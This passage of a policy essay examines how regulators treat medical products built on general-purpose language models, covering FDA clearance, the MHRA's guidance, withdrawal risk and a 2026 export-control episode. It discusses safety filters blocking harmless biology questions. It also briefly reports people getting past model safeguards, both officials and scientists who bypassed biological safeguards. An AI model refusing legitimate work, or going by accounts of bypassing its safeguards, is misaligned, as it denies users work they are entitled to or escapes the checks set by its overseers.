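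A master file would not authorise the model for medical use. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper also acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The files would be more valuable to System C's developer if they contained binding promises about notice of changes and continued availability, because information about a model's architecture is of little use to a hospital if the model changes a week later.

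### When the developer withdraws the model

A model's withdrawal is easier to notice than a hidden update, but harder to fix. Suppose the radiology firm needs 30 days to fine-tune a replacement and 60 days to test it. If the replacement also needs a new 510(k) clearance, the median review time for AI devices would add 142 days, for a total of 232. The table shows how long hospitals would be without the assistant.

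| Notice from the model's developer | New 510(k) needed | Existing plan covers the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 232 days | 90 days |
| six months | about 50 days | no interruption |
| one year | no interruption | no interruption |

The firm could avoid this problem by downloading a model and running it itself. It would then control every update, but it would have to pay for the hardware and might have to accept a less capable model. A slightly weaker assistant that stays available may be the better product for a hospital.

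### Authorised products and clinical evidence

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is the clearest example of an authorised device with a language model. According to McGuireWoods, its maker describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with a large language model. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar and symptoms by voice or text, and the software tells them how much insulin to take.

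The language model does not choose the insulin dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that a health professional sets the starting dose, the maximum and the rule for adjustments, and the software applies them. The summary lists no clinical study; the maker relied on software documentation, usability studies and an earlier insulin product with the same intended use.

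This design removes much of the risk but still relies on the language model to interpret what the patient says. Suppose a doctor sets a rule to add two units of insulin if the average of three morning readings exceeds 130. The patient reports 120, 124 and 115, which average about 120. If the model records "one fifteen" as 150, the average rises to about 131, and the patient takes two extra units even though the dosing software applied the rule correctly.

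UpDoc also has a change plan with six categories, including new insulin products, more languages and other ways to enter data. The list does not mention replacing the language model, and the FDA's summary never uses the term "language model". If a replacement could significantly affect safety, the company would probably need to submit a new application.

Other companies use foundation models for work much like System A's. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that software built on such a model received 510(k) clearance in September for finding suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A firm can therefore build a narrow device on a general-purpose model and still bring it to market through the ordinary clearance process.

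Software that drafts whole reports, like System C, is at an earlier stage. Three such tools received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation gives makers closer contact with reviewers and priority in review, but does not authorise sale. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported on the first, from Cognita, in March. Aidoc (2026) announced another in June, and Harrison.ai followed in November.

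The press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) gives results from two tests of the company's tool. In a pilot study, radiologists finished reports 49% faster when they saw a draft than when they worked alone (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In an internal test covering 14 types of urgent finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

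The time saving is large, but the second result does not show that radiologists would have accepted the software's additional findings. A draft can also contain false findings, and a hurried radiologist may accept a draft that wrongly describes a scan as normal. An independent study should measure errors in the final reports as well as the time taken to write them. Harrison.ai trained its own radiology models, so unlike System C's firm, it does not depend on another developer.

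The MHRA's programme included TORTUS, a product that uses a language model to turn medical consultations into notes. Its maker tested it in a virtual environment and alongside real consultations. About 39% of real-world notes produced without active guardrails showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose, such as material that might amount to a diagnosis, compared with 20% of those produced with guardrails.

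A guardrail that removed invented content worked in both the virtual tests and real use. Another that blocked attempts to manipulate the model worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate the model. This is a good reason to be cautious about NHS England's results from synthetic data.

TORTUS also achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, which usually means that 98.9% of the output was correct. If each statement in a 20-statement note had a 98.9% chance of being correct, about one note in five would contain at least one error. Participants in the programme warned that doctors may check less carefully as they come to trust an accurate product, so the remaining errors could be harder to catch.

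This matters because the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this trade because large studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice and may need new legal powers for the monitoring. For System C, the trade would be reasonable only if someone other than the busy radiologist regularly checked a sample of final reports.

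### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because people ask it about chest pain or blood tests. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to the August paper, as quoted by Innolitics. The FDA noted in an earlier summary, from 2024, that a device may send queries to a model that is not itself a device. System C can therefore need clearance even though the model inside it does not.

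Whether a product counts as medical depends largely on what the company claims about it. The table shows how this test applies to several uses of one language model.

| What the company offers | Likely status |
|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims, which answers a question about chest pain | not a device |
| Coach that gives general advice on diet and exercise | wellness product |
| Coach that interprets a patient's blood tests to help manage a disease | device |
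| Chatbot sold to tell patients whether they need emergency care | device |

Many products are harder to classify than these. Covington notes that the August paper does not explain which functions count as devices, and expects formal guidance could take years. For products that do count, the FDA proposes to assess what the software does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Advice on treating poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chatbot can start with general information and end by telling a patient what to do.

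Britain's regulator also looks first at what the maker claims. In July 2026, it published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance on tools that turn speech into text, many of which use general-purpose language models. MedDeviceGuide explains that a tool's status as a device depends on the purpose its maker gives in labels, instructions and promotional material, so use in a clinic does not by itself make it a device.

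The guidance also asks manufacturers to design products that people are less likely to misuse. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, the MHRA considers a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate if a better design could reduce the risk. Bristows adds that the practical consequences for these products are unclear.

The digital healthcare provider Numan presents Nu, its health coach based on a language model, as a wellness tool, but has considered having it explain users' blood tests. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not represent official policy, reports a discussion of this plan by experts and patient representatives. They thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage a condition.

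Context can matter more than any single feature. Participants regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as lifestyle advice for most people, but possibly medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug. The MHRA's programme report adds that several low-risk features can together create a medical product. For example, an AI coach that stores a user's symptoms for months may begin to monitor a disease even if its maker never announced a new purpose.

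Participants also thought "You have this disease" sounded like medical advice, while "You may have this disease" did not. This distinction would be a poor legal test because a company could add "may" to every diagnosis. Participants relied less on wording when they considered complete products. The FDA's plan to judge how strongly an answer directs the user is more sensible.

A test based on claims can also penalise careful companies. A maker that describes its chatbot as a medical product must collect evidence and limit what the chatbot says. Its users may switch to a general chatbot that answers freely. Workshop participants recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but that would deprive people of useful information, and the MHRA has no authority over products that are not devices. A narrower rule could treat an invitation to upload medical records for personal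 advice as a medical claim, despite any disclaimer. An ordinary chatbot that answered occasional health questions would remain outside device law.

Most consumer mental health products are outside FDA review. According to an FDA paper on digital mental health, app stores mostly offer them as wellness apps. The agency could start by reviewing products that advertise help for a particular illness, since those claims give it the strongest legal basis.

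### The June 2026 withdrawal

Device makers also depend on governments not to block their suppliers' models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

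Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic told AP that the order did not specify the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities.

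The government partly lifted the controls later that month. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the government was controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of OpenAI's new model. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

AP's report does not discuss hospitals or laboratories, so any estimate of the medical effects has to rest on how such products reach the market. Harm to authorised devices was probably small. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and no company could have built and tested a medical product on it and had it cleared within days. Researchers were more exposed, because a laboratory can start using a new model for drug discovery the day it is released.

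The same order would do much more damage if it applied to an established model. If the order came without notice, System C's hospitals could lose the assistant for 232 days. A rule against use by foreign nationals would cut off a British hospital and might require an American one to check the citizenship of its radiologists. The government could reduce this harm by letting existing medical products stay in use under supervision while their makers found a replacement model, unless the products created the security risk.

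### Access for legitimate researchers

Safeguards inside a model can also obstruct science without any government order. Anthropic's report on the scientists who bypassed its biological safeguards is evidence that some legitimate researchers wanted help that the safeguards blocked. It does not measure how much research the safeguards prevented, because it does not count scientists who gave up instead of bypassing them.

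Even an accurate filter will block many harmless requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose users send ten million questions about biology, 100 of them malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious questions and 1% of the harmless ones would block 95 malicious questions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Trusted access is one way to block fewer harmless questions. The developer checks who a researcher is and what the work involves, then relaxes some safeguards for that person while keeping records of use. If verified scientists sent 80% of the harmless questions that the filter blocked, giving them access would reduce wrongly blocked questions from 100,000 to 20,000. However, a dishonest researcher or someone with a stolen account might get past the filter.

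Deciding whom to trust matters as much as the filter. AP reports that Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos over cybersecurity fears, and that the government later screened companies. A system designed around large companies could overlook a university vaccine group. A better scheme for biology would accept applications from institutions of any size, give reasons for refusals and decide appeals quickly. It should also assess foreign scientists individually, since a ban by nationality would exclude many people who work in American laboratories.

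### Whether the frontier–narrow distinction still works

One view is that general-purpose models have made the distinction between frontier and narrow AI unworkable, because the same model can write software, discuss pathogens and draft a radiology report. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes the FDA's concern that changes to models and prompts make it harder to confine a product to its intended use. The model's behaviour alone took TORTUS beyond its purpose. On this view, a law that divides systems into frontier and narrow will keep misclassifying products like System C.

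The opposing view is that a law does not need to put the whole product in one group. The developer can test the general model for dangerous abilities, and the radiology firm can test the finished assistant on X-rays. The FDA's paper follows this approach by proposing to evaluate the device as hospitals will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". Separate duties would also avoid needless repetition if, for example, 300 medical companies used one general model, because each company would not have to repeat the same tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

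The second view is more convincing for products with an identifiable medical maker. UpDoc and DeepHealth's software show that regulators can review a specific task without classifying everything the underlying model might do. The first view's examples mostly show that the separate duties need to be better coordinated. Regulators could require a developer that sells a model for medical use to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for device makers to replace it. If an urgent security problem made that impossible, the developer should at least tell device makers immediately so they could switch off the affected functions.

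Dividing duties by role works less well when one company fills every role. If a frontier developer builds a radiology assistant, it should meet both sets of rules, and its device file should record any changes it makes to the model for security reasons. General chatbots are an even harder case, because patients may use them as medical products even though no company has accepted the duties of a medical product maker.
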